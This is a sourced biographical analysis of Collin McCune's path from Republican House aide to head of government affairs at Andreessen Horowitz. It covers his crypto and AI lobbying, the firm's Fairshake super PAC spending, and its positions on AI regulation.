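# Collin McCune: from congressional aide to head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz

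## Education and ten years as a House aide, from official records

Collin McCune is head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the firm, usually called a16z, in 2009. McCune oversees its political and policy strategy. He joined in November 2022 after about ten years as a Republican aide in the US House of Representatives, and at first he worked only for the firm's crypto arm.

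A head of government affairs manages a company's dealings with lawmakers and officials. The job includes lobbying, which means trying to persuade those people directly about particular bills and regulations, and deciding what the company should ask for and who else might ask for it too. In *Unlike Washington, Andreessen Horowitz has a plan to push forward crypto legislation* (Schwartz, 2022), McCune said the role involved building coalitions outside Congress that can make complicated issues simple for lawmakers, and talking regularly with lawmakers and their key staff. He had done much the same work as a House aide.

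### The posts and their dates

McCune has a bachelor's degree in public policy from Franklin & Marshall College, a liberal arts college in Lancaster, Pennsylvania. The degree is listed in his official Andreessen Horowitz biography, *Collin McCune*, which doesn't include a year. The same text appears on a speaker page, also titled *Collin McCune*, from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group. A notice below it says that speakers usually supply their own biographies and that the society does not edit them. The two pages are therefore effectively one source, probably McCune or his employer.

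His jobs in the House are better documented. Lobbyists in the United States have to disclose their earlier government posts, and the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reproduces a16z's disclosures in *Lobbying by AH Capital Management, L.L.C. (d/b/a Andreessen Horowitz)*. McCune's entry begins in 2013. A committee announcement in the transport trade journal AJOT, *Shuster announces T&I Committee staff changes* (2017), and The Block's report of his hiring, *Andreesen Horowitz hires McHenry staffer as new head of government affairs*, fill in titles that the entry condenses.

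| Years | Where in the House | Post | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | Office of Rep. Bill Shuster | Junior legislative posts | ProPublica |
| 2014 | Transportation and Infrastructure Committee | Member services coordinator | AJOT |
| 2015–17 | Transportation and Infrastructure Committee | Director of member services | AJOT |
| September 2017–2018 | Transportation and Infrastructure Committee | Director of coalitions and outreach | AJOT |
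| 2018–19 | Rules Committee | Policy director | ProPublica |
| 2019 to about late 2021 | Financial Services Committee, Republican staff | Director of member services and coalitions | The Block |
| About late 2021 to 2022 | Financial Services Committee, Republican staff | Deputy staff director | The Block |

The sources agree on the outline of his career but round up some details. The lobbying disclosure lists his whole time at Transportation as "Director (14-18)", though he started there as a coordinator. The firm credits him with "more than a decade" on Capitol Hill, but the disclosed jobs, from 2013 to the autumn of 2022, add up to slightly under ten years. These differences are minor. A more important gap is that the disclosure gives no months, so it doesn't show when in 2018 he changed committees, and one of the laws in his biography was moving through the House that year.

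### Member services and coalitions

McCune's first job was in the personal office of Shuster, a Pennsylvania Republican who had become chairman of the Transportation and Infrastructure Committee in January 2013. The disclosure lists his posts there as "LC/LA/SA," short for legislative correspondent, legislative assistant and staff assistant. A staff assistant typically answers the phones and receives visitors, a legislative correspondent drafts replies to constituents, and a legislative assistant follows a few policy areas for the member.

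House committees write most of the detail of legislation, and each party has its own aides on each committee. *Majority Staff*, a 2013 roster from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, shows how the staff was organized a year before McCune joined. A staff director and a deputy headed the staff, which also included a counsel, a budget specialist and a communications adviser. Each subcommittee, such as aviation or the Coast Guard, had its own staff director and subject experts, who usually draft the law. The roster also lists a director of member services and a director of outreach and coalitions, and McCune later held versions of both jobs.

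Member services and coalitions staff mainly build support for bills rather than draft them. Member services staff explain to members of Congress what a bill would do in their districts, find out what they object to, and track how they are likely to vote. Coalitions staff work with organised interests outside Congress. For a highway bill, those might be state transport departments, construction firms, truckers and unions, and the staff try to get them to tell their own representatives that they want the bill to pass.

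This bears on the first law in McCune's biography, the Fixing America's Surface Transportation (FAST) Act of 2015, which METRO Magazine's *Shuster to return as Transportation and Infrastructure Committee chairman* (2016) described as a five-year, $305 billion measure. According to 

According to the firm, McCune was "negotiating" the act. In the 2017 announcement, Shuster's committee said only that he had "helped coordinate support" for it and for two water infrastructure bills.

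The milder phrase is more believable. His employers at the time used it when they announced his promotion, less than two years after the law passed, and they had no reason to understate his role. It also matches his title. The two accounts don't entirely contradict each other, since an aide who tells the drafters what it would take to win a member's vote is negotiating in a sense. But the House and Senate negotiated the final text with each other. In the Congressional Record (2015), the official transcript of debates in Congress, Shuster credited that work to himself, to Peter DeFazio, the committee's ranking member (the senior member of the minority party), and to the House and Senate members appointed to reconcile the two versions. He thanked the staff of both parties for working through Thanksgiving.

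### The Rules Committee and the 2018 aviation bill

In 2018 McCune became policy director of the House Committee on Rules. The House has 435 members and can't let each of them amend every bill. Before a major bill reaches the floor, the Rules Committee writes a resolution, called a special rule, that sets how long members may debate the bill and which amendments they may offer. The House votes on the rule before it considers the bill. *The Committee*, the Rules Committee's own guide to the process, classifies rules by which amendments they allow. An open rule permits any amendment that complies with the standing rules of the House, a structured rule permits only those the committee has picked, and a closed rule bars nearly all amendments. The majority party holds nine of the committee's thirteen seats, and the Speaker uses the committee to control the floor.

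The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, which renewed the Federal Aviation Administration's programs and funding, is a good example because McCune's biography also lists it. Shuster and three colleagues introduced the House bill, H.R. 4, on April 13. The House Rules Committee's *H.R. 4—FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018* (2018) records the bill's next steps. Members had until 2 p.m. on April 19 to submit amendments. On April 24 the committee approved a structured rule by 7 votes to 3. The rule allowed one hour of general debate, split equally between the parties. After that, members could offer only the amendments on the committee's list, in the order listed, with a time limit on each. The House adopted the rule the next day, 228 to 184.

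Rob Woodall, the Georgia Republican who presented the rule, told the House that it allowed 116 amendments, just over half of those submitted: 56 from Democrats, 36 from Republicans and 24 with sponsors from both parties. Norma Torres, a California Democrat, replied that the committee had refused 138, according to the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 4, FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018* (2018). Her figure covers two bills that shared the rule, which may explain why the two counts don't match. The committee refused a bipartisan proposal to delete a research program on single-pilot cargo planes. Torres thought it deserved a vote, but the rule did not allow one. The second bill, on dams in the Columbia River basin, got a closed rule and an amendment that took effect without a separate vote when the House adopted the rule.

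The list of permitted amendments also suggests how a bill gathers support. Jim Banks of Indiana could offer one making a hangar in Fort Wayne the National Airmail Museum. Torres could offer one to help her hometown airport, and she told the House she was pleased about that even while opposing the rule. A member who can show constituents something in the bill has a reason to vote for all of it. Knowing what each member wants is the job of member services on the committee that writes the bill.

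Shuster's biggest concession was leaving his overhaul of air traffic control out of H.R. 4. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Revised House FAA Reauthorization Bill H.R. 4* (2018) explained that the rest of the bill was largely his committee's 2017 aviation bill. McCune had become director of coalitions in September 2017, when Shuster was still listing "FAA reform" among his priorities. Building outside support for the overhaul was presumably a good part of McCune's job that autumn. If so, he spent much of that time on a plan that Shuster then dropped.

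It is unclear whether McCune also worked on the rule for H.R. 4, since he may not have changed committees by April. In the debate, Woodall thanked several Transportation aides by name, including Brittany Smith, who had succeeded McCune in member services, but did not mention McCune. This is weak evidence that he had already left, because Woodall was giving examples, not a full list. The House and Senate did not agree on the final text until September. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2018) announced the agreement in the names of the four leaders of the two committees responsible. McCune's biography places his part in negotiating the law in his Transportation years, so he may have been involved only in the earlier stages.

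The biography also somewhat overstates the Rules Committee job, describing it as "overseeing the procedure for all major legislation" that came before the House. That fairly describes the committee's work, but its members vote on each rule, and its senior Republican aide was the staff director, Stephen Cote, whose name is on the title page of the House Rules Committee's *House Report 115-1130* (2019). A policy director would normally advise on those decisions and help prepare them.

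### Financial Services, in the minority

Republicans lost the House in the 2018 elections, and in 2019 McCune joined the Republican staff of the Financial Services Committee, which handles banking and securities law. He worked for Patrick McHenry of North Carolina, who later took a job at a16z himself. The firm's biography describes McCune as an adviser to "Chairman Patrick McHenry", but McHenry did not become chairman until January 2023, two months after McCune had started at a16z. Bloomberg Law's *McHenry to Take Top GOP Spot on House Financial Services Panel* (2018) reported that he would be ranking member, and Ballotpedia's *U.S. House Committee on Financial Services* lists Maxine Waters, a Democrat, as chair for the next two Congresses. The title is probably used out of habit, since people in Washington often keep using a politician's highest title, but it gives the wrong idea of McCune's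 job.

A committee chair decides which hearings the committee holds and which bills it votes on, and normally has the votes to pass them. Minority staff can draft alternatives, prepare amendments and bargain when the majority wants Republican votes. In 2020 they had more leverage because Republicans held the Senate and the White House.

Congress passed the CARES Act, a $2.2 trillion COVID-19 relief package, in March 2020. McCune's biography says he led policy initiatives that included "efforts to pass" it. The biography gives only his final title, deputy staff director, which would make him second in command of the Republican staff. But he got that post about a year before a16z hired him, and in March 2020 he was director of member services and coalitions. McHenry credited a different aide with the negotiations. In Crowdfund Insider's *Congressman McHenry Names New Staff Director for House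 Financial Services Committee*, he praised his chief counsel, Kim Betz, for "leading negotiations" on the CARES Act and two other measures "on my behalf". Both accounts can be true. Betz could have bargained over the text while McCune lined up Republican support, which "efforts to pass" would reasonably describe.

A staff biography is decent evidence of where someone worked, because lobbying disclosures and committee announcements would expose an invented post, but it is poor evidence of what one aide contributed to a law. The public record names the members who sponsor bills and cast votes. Aides draft, count votes and persuade people, mostly in meetings that leave no public trace. Dozens of them may work on a large bill, and every one can truthfully list it afterwards. Better evidence that McCune changed a particular provision would be a draft with his edits or an account from someone who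 was there. McHenry's remark about Betz is roughly that kind of evidence, since he was her boss and named the law and her role in it. The nearest equivalent for McCune is the phrase "helped coordinate support" in the 2017 announcement.

His work on crypto is even harder to measure, because the bills were unfinished when he left. McHenry had prioritized cryptocurrency before he became ranking member, and by 2022, The Block reported, he had a major role in negotiating a bipartisan framework for stablecoins, crypto tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The biography credits McCune with helping to craft stablecoin legislation and market structure bills, which would settle which tokens count as securities or commodities and which agency oversees them. In December 2022 he told Schwartz that a stablecoin bill could be a "bellwether" for the rest because it had the broadest agreement.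 Republicans had just won back the House, McHenry was weeks away from the chairmanship, and McCune was now advocating for those bills in Washington on behalf of a16z.

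## Joining the crypto arm in 2022, from the firm's announcement and his interviews

Anthony Albanese, the chief operating officer of a16z crypto, announced McCune's hiring on Andreessen Horowitz's crypto website. He wrote that the team already included former officials from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the Treasury and the Justice Department. They advised startups the firm had invested in and talked to regulators and policymakers. Albanese wanted McCune to add "a deep understanding of the U.S. legislative process".

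A former SEC lawyer can tell a startup how the agency is likely to apply existing securities law to its token, but getting Congress to change that law takes someone who knows which members might vote for a new one and what they would want in return. McCune had spent much of his House career learning this kind of thing. Albanese wanted his help with "comprehensive web3 legislation and regulation". Web3 is the industry's term for online services built on blockchains, which are shared public records of who owns which crypto tokens.

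Albanese also called crypto one of the few bipartisan issues and wrote that McCune would work with both parties. Support from both parties mattered a lot for the plan because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to advance, and neither party has held that many seats since early 2010.

The Block initially described the job as a post for the whole firm and then ran a correction.

### FTX and the December 2022 interview

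McCune started at a bad time, in early November 2022. On November 2, the news site CoinDesk published the balance sheet of Alameda Research, a trading firm owned by Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried also ran FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, and had secretly let Alameda use FTX customers' money. Customers rushed to withdraw their funds, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. Many people in Washington had seen Bankman-Fried as the crypto industry's main representative.

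Schwartz interviewed McCune for Fortune on December 16, at the end of a week in which police arrested Bankman-Fried and committees in both chambers held hearings on the collapse. a16z had no direct exposure to FTX, but its crypto fund had reportedly lost 40% of its value in the first half of the year. The SEC was also reportedly investigating whether Yuga Labs, a company in which a16z had bought a large stake, had sold unregistered securities. a16z therefore had a financial stake in the legal question that McCune would be lobbying on.

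McCune told Schwartz that FTX seemed to be "a classic case of fraud" and that such frauds were not unique to crypto. A jury found fraud a year later, when it convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts. McCune also said the failures came from "centralized structures" and therefore strengthened the case for decentralized finance, or DeFi, in which programs on a public blockchain handle trades and loans without a company holding the customers' money.

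This second claim is weaker. Customers who keep their own tokens can't lose them to an exchange that secretly lends them out, but DeFi can fail in other ways. TerraUSD, a stablecoin that relied on an automatic trading mechanism instead of dollar reserves, had collapsed in public view that May. Many people also buy crypto through centralized exchanges, including Coinbase, which a16z had backed. If centralized companies are the problem, that is, if anything, a reason to regulate Coinbase more tightly.

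Many lawmakers drew a harsher lesson from FTX. Schwartz noted that members had been quite skeptical at both hearings, and that they broadly agreed on the need for regulation but disagreed about what kind. Some thought regulators could work within existing law. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, held a version of this view. He said most tokens were already securities and the companies selling them should comply with the law. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted a new law, but hers would have extended banks' anti-money-laundering duties to much of the crypto industry, which opposed it.

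McCune replied that some lawmakers had made up their minds and that the industry should keep educating the others. He thought the collapse had turned crypto from "an elective" into something Congress had to address. He was right that many members knew little about the technology. But Gensler and Warren understood it and disagreed with the industry about how strict the rules should be, so more explanation was unlikely to change their minds.

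McCune wanted to start with stablecoins and build on bills that already had sponsors in both parties. He described his role as "a bridge between the Web3 community and Washington". He thought it helped lawmakers to hear from people with government experience, but that it was also critical for them to hear from companies building things in their own districts and states.

He therefore encouraged founders to talk to their members of Congress about what they were trying to build, though he said people who don't know Washington are often afraid of saying something wrong there. Since the subject could feel like a foreign language, he suggested starting with video games or NFTs (tokens that represent a unique item, such as a picture), which had been a "lightbulb moment" for some members. This seems a sensible way to begin a conversation, and it closely resembles what member services staff do in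 the House. But NFTs were an awkward example by then, since by Schwartz's account that market had fallen by as much as 97%.

### The first registration and the April 2023 hearing

a16z's registration as an employer of its own federal lobbyists has an effective date of January 1, 2023, about two months after McCune started. The first version, which ProPublica reproduces, covers only finance and crypto. (A later one added AI and health.) It lists "Digital Asset legislation" and "Stablecoin legislation" along with five existing laws:

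- the Securities Act of 1933, which governs how companies sell new securities to the public
- the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which governs the trading of securities and created the SEC
- the Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC enforces
- the Investment Company Act of 1940, which covers funds that pool investors' money
- the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which covers firms that manage other people's investments, including a16z itself

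The list fits the market structure debate well. If a token is a security, the two securities acts apply and the SEC regulates it. If it is a commodity, the CFTC is the natural regulator, though it has much weaker powers over ordinary buying and selling. A registration only has to name subjects, so we can't tell from this one which changes a16z wanted or whom McCune met.

The stablecoin plan soon met opposition at a House Financial Services hearing on April 19, as Schwartz (2023) reported in *Stablecoin legislation punted again as Republicans and Democrats butt heads*. The Republicans, now in the majority, had posted a 73-page bill with the text that McHenry and Maxine Waters had drafted in the previous Congress. Waters disowned it, saying that the two sides had written it before FTX collapsed and had never settled their differences, and that "we're starting from scratch".

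McCune told Schwartz that anyone who wanted to get something done would come away from the hearing thinking "Oh great, more of the same". But he found it hopeful, because the argument had been "more about process than it was actually about product".

McCune was partly right but too optimistic. Waters objected to the Republicans' use of an unfinished draft, but she also said Congress should pass a stablecoin bill very quickly. Members at the same hearing also disagreed on substance, including whether states or the federal government should supervise issuers and whether issuers should need a banking charter. Waters herself named state versus federal oversight as one of the unsettled points. That July the committee approved a Republican bill over her objections, which were largely about this issue, and the full House never voted on it. As a lobbyist quoted in the press, McCune had an obvious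 reason to sound hopeful about a bill he wanted passed.

### What became of the bills

Three crypto bills have gone further since then.

| Bill | Subject | House vote | House Democrats in favor | Senate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT21 | Market structure | 279–136, May 2024 | 71 | No vote | Expired in January 2025 |
| GENIUS Act | Stablecoins | 308–122, July 2025 | 102 | Passed 68–30, June 2025 | Became law in July 2025 |
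| Clarity Act | Market structure | 294–134, July 2025 | 78 | Blocked in September 2026 | Still pending in early December 2026 |

FIT21, the Financial Innovation and Technology for the 21st Century Act, would have assigned each token's regulator based partly on how decentralized its blockchain was. The CFTC would have overseen tokens on networks that no single person or group controlled, and the SEC would have kept many of the rest. It was the first major crypto market structure bill to pass either chamber. Gensler opposed it, and the Senate, which Democrats then controlled, never took it up.

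The GENIUS Act requires stablecoin issuers to hold a dollar of cash, short-term Treasury bills or similar safe assets for every dollar of coins they issue. In a compromise that settles the argument from the 2023 hearing, issuers with up to $10 billion in coins can choose a state regulator if the state's rules are close enough to the federal ones, while larger issuers generally come under federal supervision.

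McCune's 2022 forecast was fairly accurate about the order of events, since the first major crypto law was on stablecoins. His hope that a stablecoin bill would be a bellwether for the rest has held up less well. In one respect, the new law made the next bill, the Clarity Act, harder to pass. It barred issuers from paying interest on stablecoins but did not clearly stop exchanges from offering similar rewards, and banks, worried about losing deposits, fought to close that gap in the Clarity Act. *Slowly Then All at Once* (2026), by the law firm Cahill, describes a compromise on the issue in the Senate Banking Committee's May 2026 text, after four months of bipartisan negotiation.

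The Clarity Act had grown to more than 600 pages by the time it reached the Senate floor. It would split oversight between the SEC and the much smaller CFTC, giving most of it to the CFTC. According to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), critics saw this as a way for the industry to avoid heavy scrutiny. Industry executives denied it. Ryan VanGrack, the vice chair of Coinbase, told NPR that tens of millions of Americans were investing in products without clear oversight, and that people who hate crypto should want it regulated too. Both sides could say they favored regulation, but they still disagreed as much about how strict it should be as they had in 2022.

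On September 15, 2026, the bill fell at least ten votes short of the 60 it needed to advance. EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) gives the tally as 49–50, while Daodu's *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026) gives 50–49. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. The bill expires unless the Senate passes it by January 3, 2027, which Daodu considers unlikely.

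It's unclear how much of this record belongs to McCune. He was a registered lobbyist for a16z, and the firm listed both kinds of bill among its subjects, so it's fair to say he worked on them. News coverage of the Senate vote describes the defeat as the whole industry's and doesn't single him out. Coinbase, other companies and several trade groups were lobbying for much the same thing, which makes even a16z's effect hard to isolate.

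### Fairshake

The industry also spent heavily on elections, mainly through a super PAC called Fairshake. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Fairshake mostly buys advertising for or against candidates. It has two affiliates, Defend American Jobs, which backs Republicans, and Protect Progress, which backs Democrats.

Fairshake's best-known success came in 2024, when it spent heavily against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who then chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and Brown lost. White (2026) recalls in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake took credit almost immediately, and argues that much of the crypto PACs' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. If so, the money helps a lobbyist like McCune even when nobody mentions it in a meeting.

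a16z has been one of the three main donors from early on, with Coinbase and the crypto company Ripple. In May 2024 it gave $25 million, which brought its total to $47 million, according to Fortune (2024). That November it pledged another $23 million for the 2026 elections. Chris Dixon, who founded a16z crypto and runs it, spoke for the firm on both occasions. BNN Bloomberg (2024) quoted him as saying that other industries ask Washington to roll back rules, whereas "we have come to DC asking to establish them". The reports credit McCune with no part in these donations.

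Axios' *Leading crypto PAC has already raised $193M for 2026* (2026) reported that Fairshake and its affiliates had more than $193 million by January 2026. For the 2026 election cycle, White counted $56 million from Coinbase, $48 million from Ripple and $24 million from a16z, which was a little under a fifth of the $129 million in new money. The firm's known contributions over the two cycles total about $71 million. a16z later helped fund an AI super PAC modeled on Fairshake.

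The 2026 results were poor. Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat and won, although crypto PACs spent $64 million to stop him. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* that Bryan Steil, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee on digital assets, lost in Wisconsin despite nearly $2 million in support. Fairshake's spokesman said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White found that most of these were safe seats, that Fairshake won only 10 of 18 competitive races, and that about half of its $154.5 million had backed losing candidates. Her figures are more informative than the win rate, because a PAC can raise its win rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway.

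The network did keep one important ally, Pete Ricketts, a Republican on the Senate Banking Committee who held his Nebraska seat. It spent over $13 million opposing his independent challenger, Dan Osborn.

Fairshake's spending also leaned Republican. Grigera Naón put it at roughly $75 million supporting Republicans, $30 million supporting Democrats, and another $36 million opposing Democrats, some of it in primaries. Mueller and Wu counted 19 Republicans and 13 Democrats among the House candidates it was backing in October, in *Crypto PACs' House targets raise eyebrows* (2026). The split could have been more lopsided, but it does not fit easily with the bipartisan approach that Albanese announced in 2022, and any market structure bill in 2027 will have to pass a Democratic Congress. Two House Democrats, Steven Horsford of Nevada and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, have suggested a new version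 that both parties could support, according to EconoTimes' *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in 2027* (2026).

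## Building a firm-wide Washington operation, from disclosures and his own account

McCune's title covered only crypto in April 2023, when Fortune quoted him on the stablecoin hearing, but it later widened to the whole firm. a16z doesn't seem to have announced the change, but its page about him lists an undated talk he moderated as "a16z Head of Government Affairs" and identifies McHenry as chair of the Financial Services Committee. McHenry's chairmanship ended in January 2025, so McCune probably got the broader title in 2023 or 2024. The change may have been partly a formality, since his January 2023 lobbying registration was already for the parent firm, not the crypto arm.

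He still has the job. The firm's website gives him the same title, and in July 2026 he was the contact person for its federal lobbying registration.

### The team

McCune said on a September 2025 a16z podcast, *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, that the policy staff divide up by subject, as the firm's investors do. The firm has large efforts on crypto and on defense, where it wants to change how the Pentagon buys equipment. Other staff work on health (mainly reform of the Food and Drug Administration), financial technology, tax and the rules for venture funds. Matt Perault, who worked at Facebook from 2011 to 2019, has led AI policy since November 2024. Kevin McKinley joined in 2025 to run the work in the states.

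McCune presumably reports to Jai Ramaswamy, the chief legal and policy officer, who oversees legal, compliance and government affairs according to a16z's *AI Policy*. Perault spoke on the podcast of McCune building up "his team", so the subject specialists probably answer to McCune. The two men seem to split the AI work by skill, with Perault handling most of the policy detail and McCune the politics. Perault says McCune constantly urges him to think about how an argument sounds to someone who has just lost a job.

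The firm's lobbyists have worked for both parties. A disclosure filed with the U.S. Senate lists McCune alongside Sydney Paul, a former counsel to the Michigan Democrat Gary Peters, and Josh Arnold, a former aide to the Wyoming Republican Cynthia Lummis. ProPublica's copy of the filings also names Colin Rom, a senior adviser at the Food and Drug Administration in 2020 and 2021. McHenry became an adviser to the firm in February 2025.

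Anne Neuberger, rather than McCune, is now mainly responsible for the firm's work with foreign governments. Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser under President Biden, became the firm's first head of global affairs in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anne Neuberger joins a16z to lead global affairs* (2026). Her duties include advising the firm and its companies on international regulation, according to a16z's announcement. Ben Horowitz told Axios that nobody at the firm had relationships with governments at her level.

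### What the firm spends on lobbying

a16z's reported federal lobbying spending has grown quickly since McCune arrived. TechCrunch's *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out* gave figures for 2023, 2024 and the first half of 2025. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that is critical of the firm, has a total of $6.24 million for 2023 through 2025, which leaves about $3.5 million for 2025.

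| Period | Reported federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $950,000 | TechCrunch |
| 2024 | About $1.8 million | TechCrunch |
| 2025 | About $3.5 million | Calculated from Revolving Door Project and TechCrunch |
| January to March 2026 | $660,000 | Revolving Door Project |

In the first half of 2025, the firm slightly outspent the National Venture Capital Association, its industry's trade group. It then spent about $2 million in the second half. Its spending in the first quarter of 2026 was about a third below that pace, so 2026 may not set another record.

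A company's reported lobbying total is supposed to include what it pays outside lobbying firms. The Revolving Door Project lists $385,000 in payments from a16z to five such firms in the first quarter of 2026, the largest of which was $120,000 to Miller Strategies. If a16z followed the rule, more than half of its lobbying money that quarter went to people outside McCune's team. For 2023 through 2025, the listed payments were slightly over a quarter of the total. The firm has kept adding outside lobbyists, including Raab Government Strategies, whose *Lobbying Registration* (2026) took effect on June 1.

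These sums are large for a venture firm but small next to what the biggest technology companies spend. Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), which is more than a16z spent all year.

The firm has lobbied on more subjects as its budget has grown. TechCrunch found that defense first appeared in the firm's report for the third quarter of 2023. The disclosures that ProPublica reproduces show contacts with the Food and Drug Administration, the health department and the White House as well as Congress, but not how much the firm spent on each subject. They also leave out work in the states, where a16z has paid one California firm $360,000 since 2025, by the Revolving Door Project's count, mostly to work on AI bills.

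### Little Tech and the Biden White House

"Little Tech" is the firm's term for startups. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the biggest threat to startups and promised to support or oppose politicians on that issue alone, regardless of party. Their main worry was regulatory capture, in which big companies help write rules that new competitors can't afford to follow.

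McCune credits the founders with the idea. He explains that when he started, large companies had been lobbying in Washington for years, but nobody spoke specifically for startups, whose interests sometimes differed. He thinks five people in a garage can't follow rules written for a company with a thousand compliance staff. Perault added that many of the firm's startups have no lawyer or policy person at all. In a later conversation he said a16z had warned one of its companies about a state bill that the company hadn't been tracking and that would have essentially put it out of business.

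Critics doubt that a16z speaks for small companies. Masnick, in *ben horowitz*, a page of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, pointed out that Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years. The firm has also invested in OpenAI. Perault answers that a16z judges each proposal separately. It opposed government licenses for AI developers when some of the largest companies wanted them, and it agrees with those companies that federal law should override some state AI laws. That record suggests the claim has some substance. But an investor with stakes in both startups and OpenAI can gain from lighter rules whether they help small companies or large ones, and lawmakers seem to know this. McCune said that when he tells them a16z's interests match the country's, about half the offices want "that guy outta here".

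McCune justifies the AI team partly by citing a meeting with Biden administration officials that Andreessen and Horowitz have often described. He said he also attended and called their account "a hundred percent true and accurate". In his version, very powerful officials believed that only two or three companies would be able to compete in AI. The government would therefore tightly restrict them, and they would become something like an arm of the state. He said this alarmed the firm and helped lead it to hire Perault.

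McCune's word adds some support, but he works for the two men whose story he was confirming, and he named no officials. Masnick quotes the founders' 2024 list of people they had met, which includes the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, without tying the remarks to either. An official who expected AI to be concentrated might also have made such remarks without wanting to make it so. Perault said people often tell him not to worry about a proposal because it would cover only three to seven companies, and he thinks they mean it as reassurance.

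The administration's actual policy was less drastic. Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government, but it didn't impose licensing or limit the number of companies. Perault also acknowledges that support for open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify, was growing by the end of Biden's term. Neuberger, who had worked on the order, told Axios, in effect, that it focused on AI's risks and neglected its benefits.

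### Regulating use, not development

The firm's main position on AI is that the law should punish harmful uses and not set rules for building models. Perault said on the September podcast that the position predated him. He credited it to McCune, Andreessen, Horowitz and Ramaswamy in a 2026 a16z conversation, *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*.

Under this approach, someone who uses AI to commit fraud or to discriminate illegally would face the same penalties as someone who did it without AI. Legislators would make clear that "the AI did it" is no defense, and give enforcement agencies more money and technical training. Congress would set any rules for developing models, because those affect the national market, while states would police harmful conduct within their borders. McCune says that people mistake this for a call for no regulation, and that he couldn't think of any case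 in which the firm was arguing for none.

Perault's favorite example is Colorado. A 2024 law there required companies to determine whether their AI systems were "high risk", for instance because they helped decide who got a job, and if so, to assess them for bias. Colorado's governor and attorney general pressed for changes, and during a special session in August 2025 legislators considered an alternative that would only have confirmed that using AI to break the state's anti-discrimination law is illegal. Perault preferred this because it targeted the harm directly instead of requiring paperwork that might not reduce it. The legislature instead postponed the original law from February to June 2026.

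He has a point about the paperwork, since a company can complete an assessment and still discriminate. But an applicant rejected by a computer usually can't tell whether the system was biased, and an attorney general can't prosecute a violation that nobody has noticed. Assessments at least require someone to check for bias. A startup that only uses a hiring tool could reasonably have lighter duties than the company selling it, which would address some of Perault's concern while preserving a way to detect violations.

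McCune suspects that people who find use-based rules inadequate often have other goals. He thinks some members of Congress regret not doing more about the internet in the 1996 Telecommunications Act and are using AI bills to reopen arguments about privacy and online speech. He compared them to people who joined the crypto debate because they wanted to rewrite securities law. He may well be right about some members, but their motives don't determine whether their proposals are good.

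McCune, Ramaswamy and Perault also signed a16z's written recommendations for the White House's National AI Action Plan in 2025. The recommendations asked for a strategy to keep the United States competitive in AI. The three also signed a submission to the National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, asking for shared research infrastructure and more attention to startups. The Action Plan, published that July, supported open-source AI and shared computing resources. McCune thought it mattered mainly because it shifted the emphasis from safety "with a splash of innovation" to winning while keeping people safe. It's hard to know how much a16z contributed to the plan because, as Perault noted, many companies had submitted similar comments.

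### Licenses, benchmarks and safety frameworks

McCune objects most strongly to licensing, which would require developers to get a government agency's approval before releasing a model. On the podcast, he compared it to nuclear power, saying that the United States had built only two or three new plants in the 50 years since it set up its regulatory system. He said this was never the intended policy and that the same thing could happen to AI. The comparison is a fair warning about unintended effects, but regulation was only one cause of the lack of new plants. Construction costs and cheap natural gas also made nuclear plants unattractive, and neither has an obvious counterpart in AI.

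Perault uses "licensing" more broadly than most people do. He includes any rule that requires a model to reach a certain score on a government test before release. He puts voluntary certification in roughly the same category if companies that pass get protection from lawsuits, because startups that can't afford the process would be at a disadvantage.

McCune has a similar worry about benchmarks, or standard tests, written by the industry. He imagined the ten biggest AI companies drafting tests for a regulator to approve, as sometimes happens in finance, and designing them so that no newcomer could compete. This is probably his best argument, because companies that write the rules for their own market have an obvious incentive to make entry expensive. It is an argument against the largest companies as much as against regulators.

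His case against state safety frameworks is weaker. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish how they manage severe risks. McCune said such measures sound innocuous but may not keep people safe, and that they favor companies "with the most lawyers". However, SB 53's publishing requirement applies only to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Companies that size can afford lawyers, and a five-person startup doesn't have to comply. Perault replies to this kind of point that a16z wants many companies, not just a few, to build the most advanced models. But a startup could build such models and grow for quite a while before it reached the revenue threshold.

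McCune does accept some new rules. He wants "real rules and restrictions" on children's use of AI, but opposes banning people under 18 from using it. He argued that a ban would rule out schools such as Alpha School, where children learn partly from AI tutors at their own pace. He also complained that legislators were using children's bills as a "shell" for broader bans. Consistent with his position, the firm paid to oppose California's AB 1064, a bill to restrict chatbots for children, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. McCune suggested adding a strong version of the Kids Online Safety Act, a long-debated bill with sponsors in both parties, to a federal AI package, partly because it would attract Democratic votes, though he thought it had some problems.

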